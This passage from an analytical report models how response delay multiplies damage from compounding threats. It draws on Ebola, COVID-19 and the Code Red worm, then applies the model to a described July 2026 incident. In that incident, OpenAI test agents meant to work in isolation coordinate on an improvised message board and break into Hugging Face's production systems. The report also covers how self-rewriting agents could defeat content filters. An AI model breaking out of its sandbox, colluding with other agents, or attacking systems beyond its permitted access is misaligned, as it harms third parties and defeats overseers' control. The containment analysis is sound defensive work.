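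Epidemiologists have run into this difficulty with real outbreaks. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of K stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. By then growth has already begun to slow, and the estimate comes too late to guide the first decisions.

An early estimate of K can also be too low. In *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (2014), Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to Ebola cases in Liberia and estimated a final size of about 5,000 (95% confidence interval 4,574 to 5,445). They were right that the exponential phase was over, but Liberia eventually reported 10,678 cases, according to the final counts in *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2016). A twofold error in K moves the response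 window by just one doubling time. It would have made little difference to a fast response, but if the response is slower than the window, the damage is twice the estimated amount.

Even a curve that is clearly bending may not be about to flatten. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modeled Spain's first COVID-19 lockdown by including a group of people who were confined but could leave confinement. In their model, if confinement is too weak, the outbreak shifts from fast to slower exponential growth. With their median estimates for Spain, their formula gives a doubling time of 1.7 days before the lockdown and a long-run doubling time of 31 days after it began. For several weeks in between, the curve bends in much the same way as one that will peak.

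Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. The lockdown brought cases to a peak in 26% of the fitted outcomes and only slowed their growth in the rest. Cases actually peaked around 18 April, after the government had tightened the restrictions on 30 March. Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data that had no errors or gaps, using parameters that would keep the outbreak growing. The fit still gave a 3% chance that growth would stop, so better data would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

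In an AI crisis, a partial shutdown that closes some of the routes by which agents spread could produce the same bend. The count may seem to level off for a while, then go on doubling at a slower pace. Managers who relax at the first sign of a bend are assuming that growth has a ceiling before they can observe one.

### What the 2014 Ebola forecast got wrong

In September 2014, CDC published the best-known forecast of this kind, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. They estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million cases in total, based on an estimate of 2.5 actual cases for each reported one. Cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days at the time.

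The epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. Comparing that number with the forecast of 1.4 million exaggerates the error, because the forecast includes unreported cases. The 28,600 also includes cases in Guinea, which the forecast left out. Liberia and Sierra Leone together reported 24,802 cases, so the forecast of reported cases was about 22 times the actual number.

Meltzer and colleagues checked the model's estimates against reports from about two weeks after their last data, and the estimates were within 9% in both countries. Two weeks is less than one doubling time, so the check was too short to test whether growth would stay exponential. The January figure extended the same trend for almost five months. The researchers warned that people might change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and that it might be better to limit projections to about three months.

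The forecast also assumed no further intervention, and that assumption did not hold. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes its lower later estimates to the actions people took after August, including new treatment units, home care kits and community education. The forecast contributed to those actions. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's work, calls the model key to the speed and scale of the international response. It would be unfair to count the forecast as a failed prediction, because it was a warning that people acted on.

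Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, tried to measure the effect of the response in Liberia. The original model implied about 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October 2014, but the country reported 6,525. They refitted the model to the real counts and then removed the effect of isolating patients from 23 September onward. This added 9,097 cases, bringing the total to about 15,300. On these figures, isolation in those five and a half weeks explains a little over half of the gap, and something else must explain the remaining 7,700 or so cases.

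Isolation alone probably achieved less than this. Washington and Meltzer estimated the share of patients in each kind of care by adjusting it until the model matched the reported cases, rather than by counting patients directly, so a slowdown with another cause would have looked like successful isolation. Their category of community care also included safer burials and less contact with the sick.

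*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives some evidence that cases in Gueckedou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, grew more slowly than exponentially before any large-scale intervention. National totals looked exponential partly because the epidemic kept reaching new districts while older local outbreaks slowed. But Viboud and colleagues estimated p for Gueckedou at 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.0. Since p = 1 means exponential growth, the data do not rule it out.

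Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, tested whether the Ebola epidemic could have stopped by itself. They divided the population into a small high-risk group and everyone else, and assumed that the outbreak faded once it had infected most of the high-risk group. For Liberia, a model with a high-risk group of 2,500 people matched the total number of cases well. But in the best fits, members of such a group had more than 1,000 times the ordinary risk and made up nearly half of all cases. Health workers, the most obvious high-risk group, had about 100 times the ordinary risk and made up less than 10% of cases. Uekermann and colleagues concluded that differences in risk were unlikely to be the whole explanation, and favored the idea that people became more careful after seeing Ebola in their own community.

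A study of one Liberian county supports this. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* fitted a model to cases from June and July 2014 and included the later expansion of treatment units but no change in behavior. Half of its simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, a large overestimate. The model fitted the real outbreak well only when it included people gradually becoming more cautious.

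Caution of this kind is partly in the growth law and partly in the response, and nobody has cleanly separated the two, so a modeler can easily count it twice. If p comes from past epidemics, it already includes the reactions of the people who lived through them, and a modeler who then subtracts a response will underestimate the final damage. Low values of p from Ebola may also be a poor guide to AI agents, because villagers could see their neighbors falling ill, while the owner of a compromised router may have no reason to unplug it.

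The forecast was more useful for comparing delays than for predicting a total. In one scenario, Meltzer and colleagues found that delaying a large expansion of treatment by a month roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases, from 1,335 to 4,178. For comparison, the delay multiplier for 30 days with a 20-day doubling time is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

### Growth that is faster than exponential

Growth can also speed up. In Crawley and Tanaka's model of cooperating agents, the doubling time falls as the population grows. Improvements to the agents could also shorten it. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster.

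A model of such growth can fail by reaching infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. With p = 1.5, r = 0.231 and one unit at the start, the solution to the generalized equation is 1/(1 − 0.1155t)², which becomes infinite after 8.7 days. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1960 three researchers fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but the population was still finite when the paper was written a month before that date.

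In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that such singularities partly result from treating improvement as continuous. An AI system has to finish its research, and someone has to train or modify the next system, before another round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen by any given date, and there is no singularity.

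Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose a quantity A starts at 1 and increases by A² every three days. In 15 days, it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Doubling every three days would have brought it to 32.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a delay between making an improvement and putting it to use. They write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × [k × A(t − d)]^λ

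The delay is d, and c and k are constants. The exponent λ measures how much additional AI labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β and there is no delay, A becomes infinite in finite time. Any fixed delay prevents this. To see why, substitute B = A^β, which turns the equation into

dB/dt = constant × B(t − d)^(λ/β)

During each period of length d, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from the previous period. Those values are finite, so B can increase only by a finite amount before the next period begins.

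With Li and colleagues' illustrative values, the version without a delay reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a hundredfold improvement becomes a ten-thousandfold one in 6.4 months and a hundred-millionfold one in 12.8. The proof applies only when all the feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover systems in which some improvements take effect at once.

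Both papers describe capability, and capability isn't damage. The connection to a delay model is that more capable agents might spread faster, which would raise r during the crisis. If r starts at 0.231 per day and doubles every 30 days (an invented rate), adding up the growth rate over the lag gives

D(L) = D0 × exp[10 × (2^(L/30) − 1)]

| Response lag | Multiplier with constant r | Multiplier with rising r |
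|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 14 days | 25 | 46 |
| 30 days | 1,024 | about 22,000 |

If the growth rate rises, the number of machines reaches the same ceiling sooner. With K at 1,000 and one machine at the start, the time to reach K falls from 30 days to less than 23.

Acceleration can be as hard to recognise early as a slowdown. In a version of the model without a delay, Li and colleagues ask how many improvements an ideal observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% error rate. If every improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about nine, and by then less than a tenth of the expected time to the singularity remains. The warning comes much earlier when progress consists of many small steps. If each improvement adds only 1%, about 60% of the time remains, according to their approximate formula.

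Ord expects even an explosive process to hit limits, first on how short a generation can be and later on capability itself. Growth would then speed up for a while, settle into a faster exponential and finally flatten like a logistic curve. A growth rate that rises to a maximum is therefore more plausible than a constant r or a singularity.

### What sets the ceiling in an AI crisis

Agents need computing power to run on, vulnerable systems to spread to, and often money to pay for what they can't steal. Whichever of these runs out first sets K. Suppose the available computing power could support a million agents, 50,000 vulnerable machines can run one agent each, and the agents can obtain $1 million a day while each costs $100 a day to run. Money is then the tightest limit, and K is 10,000 agents. If there are 10 agents at first and their number doubles every 3 days, W is about 30 days. If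 the agents learned to run entirely on machines they had broken into and no longer had to pay, K would rise to 50,000, but W would increase by only 7 days.

Defenders can sometimes lower K. Patching vulnerable machines removes future targets, but agents keep the machines they already hold, so patching alone cannot bring the count down. Cutting off rented computing power or payments can reduce the count because running agents depend on them. The Code Red worm slowed only when it ran short of vulnerable machines, after it had done most of its damage.

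K can also rise in the middle of a crisis. An agent that discovers a new software flaw gains a new set of targets, and a curve that had flattened may start to climb again. The Ebola epidemic in Guinea similarly came in two phases that a single logistic curve could not reproduce. In their 2014 paper, Chowell and colleagues recommended treating the number of people at risk as variable during an outbreak, and the same advice applies to the number of vulnerable machines.

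Ord lists several possible ceilings on AI capability, including the limits of current chips and algorithms and gaps in the training data. These ceilings may slow the rise of r, but they don't limit damage directly, because a system that has stopped improving can keep spreading until it runs out of machines.

A ceiling is reassuring only if people could live with the damage it allows. The logistic curve reaches an intolerable level Dmax at

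t = T × log2(Dmax/D0) + T × log2[(K − D0)/(K − Dmax)]

The first term is the latest safe moment under exponential growth. The second is the extra time that the ceiling provides. For 10 compromised machines at the start and a limit of 1,000, the first term is about 20 days, and the second depends on K:

| Ceiling K | Extra time before damage reaches 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about half a day |
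| 2,000 | 3 days |
| 1,100 | 10 days |
| 1,000 or less | Damage never reaches the limit |

A ceiling on losses ten times as high as the boundary gives responders almost no extra time. Losses that start at $1 million and double every 3 days pass Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion boundary after 31 days. If the accounts within the agents' reach held $14 billion in total, losses would pass the boundary only half a day later.

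The same is true of the hospital network that fails once an attacker has disabled 1,000 machines. If it owns 2,000 vulnerable machines, the logistic model correctly predicts that the number of disabled machines will level off at 2,000, but the hospital will have stopped treating patients about ten days before the curve looks flat.

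## What epidemics and computer worms show about delay

Nobody has measured an AI crisis in which damage doubled for weeks, so a modeler has to use other things that spread to check how much damage delay adds. COVID-19 is the best-studied case of governments responding late to exponential growth. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, resemble rogue AI agents more closely and can spread far faster than any disease.

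### Acting a week earlier against COVID-19

Nobody can observe what an earlier response to an epidemic would have achieved, so researchers estimate it with a counterfactual simulation. They fit a model to the real epidemic, move the response to an earlier date and run the model again.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, modeled the epidemic county by county. In their model, people infect others in their own county and carry the virus elsewhere when they commute or travel. They used reported infections, deaths and movement data to estimate how transmission changed between 15 March and 3 May 2020, and found that it fell markedly. They then simulated the same sequence of falling transmission rates starting one or two weeks earlier.

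Most of the public debate concerned the preprint from May 2020. According to The Scientist's *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns*, the preprint concluded that acting one week earlier would have prevented 36,000 of the country's 65,300 deaths by 3 May. Scientific American's *Counterfactual Experiments Are Crucial but Easy to Misunderstand* says that this would also have prevented more than 700,000 cases, and that acting two weeks earlier could have prevented over 50,000 deaths. The published paper gives different figures, so it is safer to say that acting one week earlier would have prevented about half of all deaths than to use the exact counts.

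Under pure exponential growth, a week's delay would have this effect if deaths doubled about every 6 days. The national figure averages over places at very different stages of the epidemic. For the New York metropolitan area, the preprint estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented more than 80% of deaths.

The delay multiplier is easiest to see in a simpler model of COVID-19 in England. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) models only the daily growth of confirmed cases, to avoid uncertain assumptions about the disease, such as how long people stay infectious. New cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day after the government asked people to keep their distance. Once the lockdown took effect, new cases fell by 4% a day.

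Moving both measures a week earlier removes seven days of growth at 21% a day. Since 1.21^7 is about 3.8, total cases should fall by 74%, and the full simulation also gave 74%. For a two-week shift, both methods give 93%.

Arnold and colleagues also found that acting a week earlier could have cut the time England needed in lockdown from 69 days to 35. Cases fell much more slowly than they had risen, so undoing one week of early growth took about 33 days. An AI crisis would have the same asymmetry if agents spread faster than responders could remove them. Each day of delay could then add several days of shutdown.

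In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) used a far more detailed model of England, with separate age groups, hospitals and care homes. They estimated that locking down a week earlier could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, and that a week's delay would have raised them to 132,800.

A model from Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis indicates that delaying local restrictions by two weeks would have raised deaths there from 482 to 3,292. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning and colleagues simulated starting strict restrictions in Germany five days earlier or later. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that this changed total cases at least threefold.

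The last column of the table gives the doubling time at which the simple delay multiplier would produce the same effect.

| Place and model | Change in timing | Effect | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Pei and colleagues (preprint) | 7 days earlier | Deaths divided by 2.2 | 6.1 days |
| England, Arnold and colleagues | 7 days earlier | Cases divided by 3.9 | 3.6 days |
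| England, Knock and colleagues | 7 days earlier | Deaths divided by 1.9 | 7.6 days |
| England, Knock and colleagues | 7 days later | Deaths multiplied by 2.7 | 4.8 days |
| St. Louis, Washington University School of Medicine | 14 days later | Deaths multiplied by 6.8 | 5.1 days |
| Germany, Dehning and colleagues | 5 days earlier or later | Cases change at least threefold | 3.2 days or less |

These values are close to the doubling times of 3 to 6 days that researchers measured in several countries before their lockdowns. The simple formula is therefore a fair summary of much more complicated models. This agreement provides only limited support for the formula, because all of these models assume that infections compound.

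London provides a rough check on the formula. Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so it was further along there when the national lockdown began. At 21% growth a day, a two-week head start should mean about 14 times as many infections. But by December, about 22% of Londoners had caught the virus, roughly three times the 8% in the South West. The December figures include part of the second wave, and Londoners may have become cautious sooner because the epidemic reached them first. Even so, the head start appears to have done much less damage than the formula predicts.

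### The dispute over the UK estimate

In November 2025, the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK's governments had done "too little, too late". Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that modeling shows this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It adds that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

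The estimate of 23,000 comes from the model by Knock and colleagues. Their 95% credible interval for deaths with an earlier lockdown is 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for saying that modeling had "established" the reduction. The summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown, but the regulator confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who gave the Inquiry the estimate, that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier.

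With the growth rates from Arnold and colleagues, moving only the lockdown a week earlier would have cut cases by roughly 40%, compared with 74% for moving both measures. Moving the lockdown alone would have replaced a week of 6% daily growth, while moving both would also have removed a week of 21% daily growth.

The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" was "too definitive", but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and did not change. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled historical fact. They have a point about the wording, but the uncertainty in the number is compatible with the conclusion that an earlier response would have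 saved many lives.

### Whether people had already changed their behavior

The main objection to these counterfactuals is that people don't wait for orders to stay at home. If they had already begun to do so, the official lockdown explains less of the fall in infections, and moving its date would have changed less.

The English data give this objection some support. The lockdown began on 24 March, and its effect on confirmed cases appeared between 3 and 7 April, 10 to 14 days later. The voluntary measures began on 17 March, but growth slowed between 20 and 23 March, only 3 to 6 days later. That is a short time for newly infected people to fall ill and get tested, so some of the slowdown probably began before the government asked for these measures.

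*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that, among regions with such orders, the date of the order had only a modest effect on the time until cases and deaths peaked, although regions that acted especially late took much longer to reach their peaks. Delay causes most of its harm by making the peak higher, so the date of the peak is a poor measure of the harm from a late order.

Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the American preprint, made the related criticism that the model treated all interventions as a single package and so could not show which of them mattered.

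The modelers reply that they meant to move the whole package. Pei and colleagues shifted the entire measured fall in transmission, whatever had caused it, and Ferguson explains the English model similarly. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that uncertainty, economic worries and slow public compliance make earlier action harder in practice than in a simulation, but pointed out that South Korea and Italy were already responding aggressively by the end of February. Four climate researchers defended the method in Scientific American, arguing that counterfactuals are standard scientific practice and that the effect of a small delay matters more than the exact number of deaths.

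This answer is sound, but it limits the estimates to the value of everyone changing their behavior a week earlier, which a government only partly controls. In an AI crisis, damage may likewise stop growing well before or well after an official gives an order. A modeler who wants to know what a faster official decision is worth should first estimate what companies and computer owners would do without one.

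### Code Red

Computer owners did very little during the outbreak of the Code Red worm. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used the worm to study how quickly a defense would have to react. Code Red began to spread on 19 July 2001 through a documented flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable server it found. The worm reached almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, peaking at 2,000 a minute. One estimate put the direct cost of recovery, including from later strains, at more than $2.6 billion.

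Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, about 27 times as long as the worm took to spread. Thousands still had not fixed it after six weeks. Some network managers blocked the worm's traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the outbreak.

Moore and colleagues concluded that security updates would come too late, because people usually need days to write and test them. Blocking the worm's traffic looked more promising. A program can recognise a worm without any information about the flaw it exploits, so a defender could automate the whole process.

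They modeled the spread with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate depends on how often an infected machine finds a vulnerable one:

r = probe rate × N / 2^32

A probe is one attempt to reach another machine. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible internet addresses, so if the number of vulnerable machines, N, is 360,000, about one probe in 12,000 reaches one of them. At 10 probes a second, each infected machine finds a target about every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes.

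If the worm starts from one machine, the response window W is then just over four hours. The simulated worm spread faster than the real one, but Moore and colleagues expected future worms to spread even faster.

### How quickly a defense has to react

The simulations varied a defense's reaction time, its method of blocking the worm, and how much of the internet took part. Reaction time runs from when a machine is infected to when the defense blocks it, and includes detecting the infection and informing everyone who takes part.

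One method is address blacklisting, in which every participant ignores traffic from machines known to carry the worm. Defenders have to identify each newly infected machine separately. The other method is content filtering, in which participants block any traffic that contains the worm's recognisable code, so one detection is enough to stop every copy.

When every machine took part, blacklisting kept infections below 1% for a day only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, because an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find its next victim. If the defense blocks it sooner, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out; otherwise, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

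The reaction time must be less than 1/r, or 1.44 doubling times. The limit for correcting damage using old information was also 1.44 doubling times, although the danger in that case was overcorrection.

Content filtering allowed a delay of two hours, six times as long. The worm spreads freely until the filter starts, then stops everywhere at once. With a 14-minute doubling time, infections double nearly nine times in those two hours.

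Faster worms leave less time to respond. If a worm sent 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10% would require reacting within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering would have to start within 2 minutes. In January 2003, the Slammer worm came close to this pace, doubling about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold while a person spent one minute reading an alert.

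Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. With the same two-hour reaction time and filters at the borders of 75% of networks, chosen at random, the simulated worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

Speed could not make up for gaps in coverage. Against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18%, even if they reacted in less than a second. The filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm spread through the rest. An AI response with the same weakness might perform very well in a drill and still fail in a real crisis because a few providers didn't take part.

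### Luck in the first hours

Worms with identical code can spread at quite different speeds. In 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, the average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but a defender who wanted to be prepared for 95% of outbreaks had to plan for 80%. Moore and colleagues used this 95th percentile in the rest of their work because a defense designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

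The difference comes from the first few infections. A worm that happens to infect several machines early has more machines searching for new victims, and it keeps this lead. Going from 55% to 80% on the logistic curve takes about 24 minutes, so a lucky start put a worm about 1.7 doubling times ahead.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose an outbreak starts from a single machine, and each infected machine infects others independently at the same average rate. After many doublings, but before the ceiling matters, the outbreak's size is the average size multiplied by a random factor that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The probability that this factor exceeds x is e^(−x), so one outbreak in 20 is more than ln 20 (about 3) times the average size, or more than about 1.6 doublings above it.

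If damage doubles every 3 days, a planner who expects an outbreak to begin with one machine should therefore bring every deadline forward by almost 5 days. Luck matters less when the outbreak starts with more machines, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. With 10 starting machines, the 95th percentile is about 1.6 times the average, and the adjustment falls to 2 days.

This uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about the response lag. It remains even if the responders know the growth rate exactly and always take the same time to act.

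### What applies to AI crises

Early action should be valuable against any damage that compounds, as it is in epidemics. Knock and colleagues estimated that starting England's lockdown a week earlier could have prevented 23,000 deaths, while keeping it in place for two extra weeks could have prevented about 8,300. Waiting for better information is also less useful when growth is fast. The modeling paper *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that when an epidemic grows quickly, there is effectively no time to learn about it before deciding.

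When an epidemic is stopped early, fewer people catch the disease, so fewer become immune. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner. Containing AI agents early would similarly leave most of the vulnerable machines untouched but still open to attack, so their owners would have to repair them before anyone lifted the restrictions.

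The case for automatic containment depends on the doubling time. Worms that double in minutes or seconds leave no time for human decisions. If AI agents double every 3 days, the blacklisting limit of 1.44 doubling times is 4.3 days. A well-prepared team could meet that limit, but the 21-day response in the earlier example would be too slow.

Automatic limits can also help before anyone detects an attack. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal by Matthew Williamson to restrict how often each machine can contact new machines. If everyone adopted it, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. Growth would still be exponential, but a similar limit on AI agents would give responders more time.

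Such a limit might disrupt AI agents more than web servers, since legitimate agents may also contact many new systems. A false alarm can block legitimate activity, and the faster a system reacts, the less time it has to check the alarm.

Epidemics and computer worms are least comparable to AI crises where planning matters, because an AI agent could choose valuable targets, hide when it noticed a search, or rewrite its own code. Code Red picked its targets at random and used the same code in every copy, and a biological virus does not plan a new route when a government announces a lockdown.

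Agents that rewrote their own code would especially weaken content filtering. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, a filter would need a separate signature for each infected machine and work no better than a blacklist. For a worm like Code Red, the longest safe reaction time would then fall from two hours to 20 minutes. With a 3-day doubling time, it would fall from about 26 days to 4.3. Cutting off payments or rented computing power would still work against agents that depend on them.

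Moore and colleagues discuss hypothetical "Flash Worms", which would carry a list, prepared in advance, of all vulnerable machines. Rough estimates suggested that within a few minutes these worms could infect more machines than Code Red. An AI agent that could compile such a list itself would not need a programmer to prepare the attack.

Code Red could use only one flaw, so its set of targets was also fixed. An agent that found a second flaw could infect more machines and would spread faster. The growth rate in the worm model is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable machines, because the chance that a random probe succeeds is proportional to N. If the second flaw doubled N, the doubling time would fall from 14 minutes to 7, and the blacklisting limit from 20 minutes to 10.

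## Applying the model to the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

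Most figures for the spread come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. The dates of OpenAI's alerts and decisions come from its own technical report.

### Two clocks

The model needs one clock for the spread and another for the response. All times are in UTC.

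| Date | Spread | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message on an earlier board | |
| Late May | | One OpenAI team sees board activity |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | | After another alert, OpenAI rebuilds the service that hosted the board |
| 8 July, 23:00 | First message on the main board | |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted | |
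| 9 July, 05:00 | 76 agents have posted | |
| 10–11 July | New batches of agents start | |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
| 13 July | About 1,200 agents have taken part | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Agents are attacking OpenAI's own systems | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to start stopping runs at 17:37 |
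| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

Rebuilding the service on 6 July erased the earlier board but gained very little time. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00. Agents were exchanging messages again about 19 hours later.

### Fitting the first hours

The simplest choice for D(t) is the number of agents that had posted on the main board. That number grew from one to 53 in three hours, which is 5.7 doublings, so the doubling time was about 31 minutes.

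At that pace, the number of agents would have doubled 483 times by the alert on 19 July. The result has 146 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. In fact the pace changed within hours:

| Period | Agents that had posted or taken part | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| Next 3 hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
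| Next 115 hours, to the end of 13 July | 76 to about 1,200 | 29 hours on average |

Even the slower pace of the second period would have produced about 600 trillion agents by 19 July.

A modeler who noticed the slowdown on the morning of 9 July could still have badly underestimated the eventual total. A logistic curve with a doubling time of 24 minutes and a ceiling of 76 agents fits the counts of 53 and 76 exactly, but the eventual total was about 16 times that ceiling.

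The same two counts also fit a curve with no compounding. Suppose about 94 running agents could find the board, and each had a 24% chance of finding it in any given hour, regardless of how many others already had. Then 53 agents would have found it after three hours and 76 after six. More messages may have made the board easier to notice, which would be a form of compounding, but these counts aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

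The attack spread mainly from one post to many agents at once, rather than from agent to agent. After one agent posted a working method to the board on 11 July, hundreds of others switched to the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand and found that over 90% joined. Participation was about 20% when the method appeared, so recruitment from the board could have increased it no more than fivefold.

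### What limited the growth

If the ceiling K was the 1,200 agents that eventually took part, the response window W was 5.4 hours at the initial doubling time. If 30,000 agents could have joined (an invented figure consistent with "tens of thousands"), W was 7.8 hours. OpenAI took more than ten days to respond, so the initial growth rate is almost useless for predicting the final count.

The supply of agents matters much more. A logistic equation can include it if the ceiling moves:

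dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/S(t))

N is the number of agents that have joined, and S(t) is the number launched by time t that would join given enough time. When r is large, N soon catches up with S(t) and then levels off until the next launch. Suppose 100 agents have joined and a new batch adds 400 more that would eventually join. With a 31-minute doubling time, 95% of the 500 would have joined within about 3.3 hours.

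This is broadly what happened, since many more agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Real agents probably joined more slowly than the equation implies, because many worked on their own tasks first. From 8 to 13 July, an average of about 240 agents joined per day. For a delay of several days, that average is a better guide than the 31-minute doubling time, although it would change with the launch schedule.

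S(t) was also much smaller than the number of agents launched. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. OpenAI could therefore have lowered the ceiling by removing the unsolved tasks, giving agents smaller reasoning budgets, or launching fewer agents.

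In Crawley and Tanaka's population model, this would count as growth from outside, because the agents on the board came from OpenAI's test runs rather than being copied by other agents.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an unexpected external process probably ended these runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together, but it could not establish the cause.

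The damage continued with fewer agents. The remaining agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal network late on 12 July and downloaded private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass exit.

Damage can also be measured by counting affected systems instead of agents. The agents first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, the programs that handle uploaded datasets, at 16:07 on 11 July. They eventually reached 41 workers. Hugging Face's timeline ends 46 hours after that first command, so the average doubling time was at most 8.6 hours. If the number doubled at a steady rate over those 46 hours, cutting off access a day earlier would have limited it to about six workers. OpenAI gives no counts in between, so the reduction could have been much larger or smaller.

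### Where OpenAI's time went

The length of each stage in OpenAI's response lag depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Stage | From the earlier board, 12 May | From the main board, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 14 days, until a team saw board activity | 10.5 days, until the alert on 19 July |
| Recognition and decision | About 54 days | 5.6 hours |
| Total until OpenAI began stopping runs | 68 days | 10.8 days |

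The May clock measures how long OpenAI took to deal with a type of behavior, while the July clock measures how long it took to deal with one outbreak. The July clock is the right one for fitting the growth of the main board, but it makes recognition look fast because it leaves out the weeks when people at the company had already seen similar activity.

Responders found signs of the problem during the 54 days. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, they traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, which was more a failure of decision than of detection.

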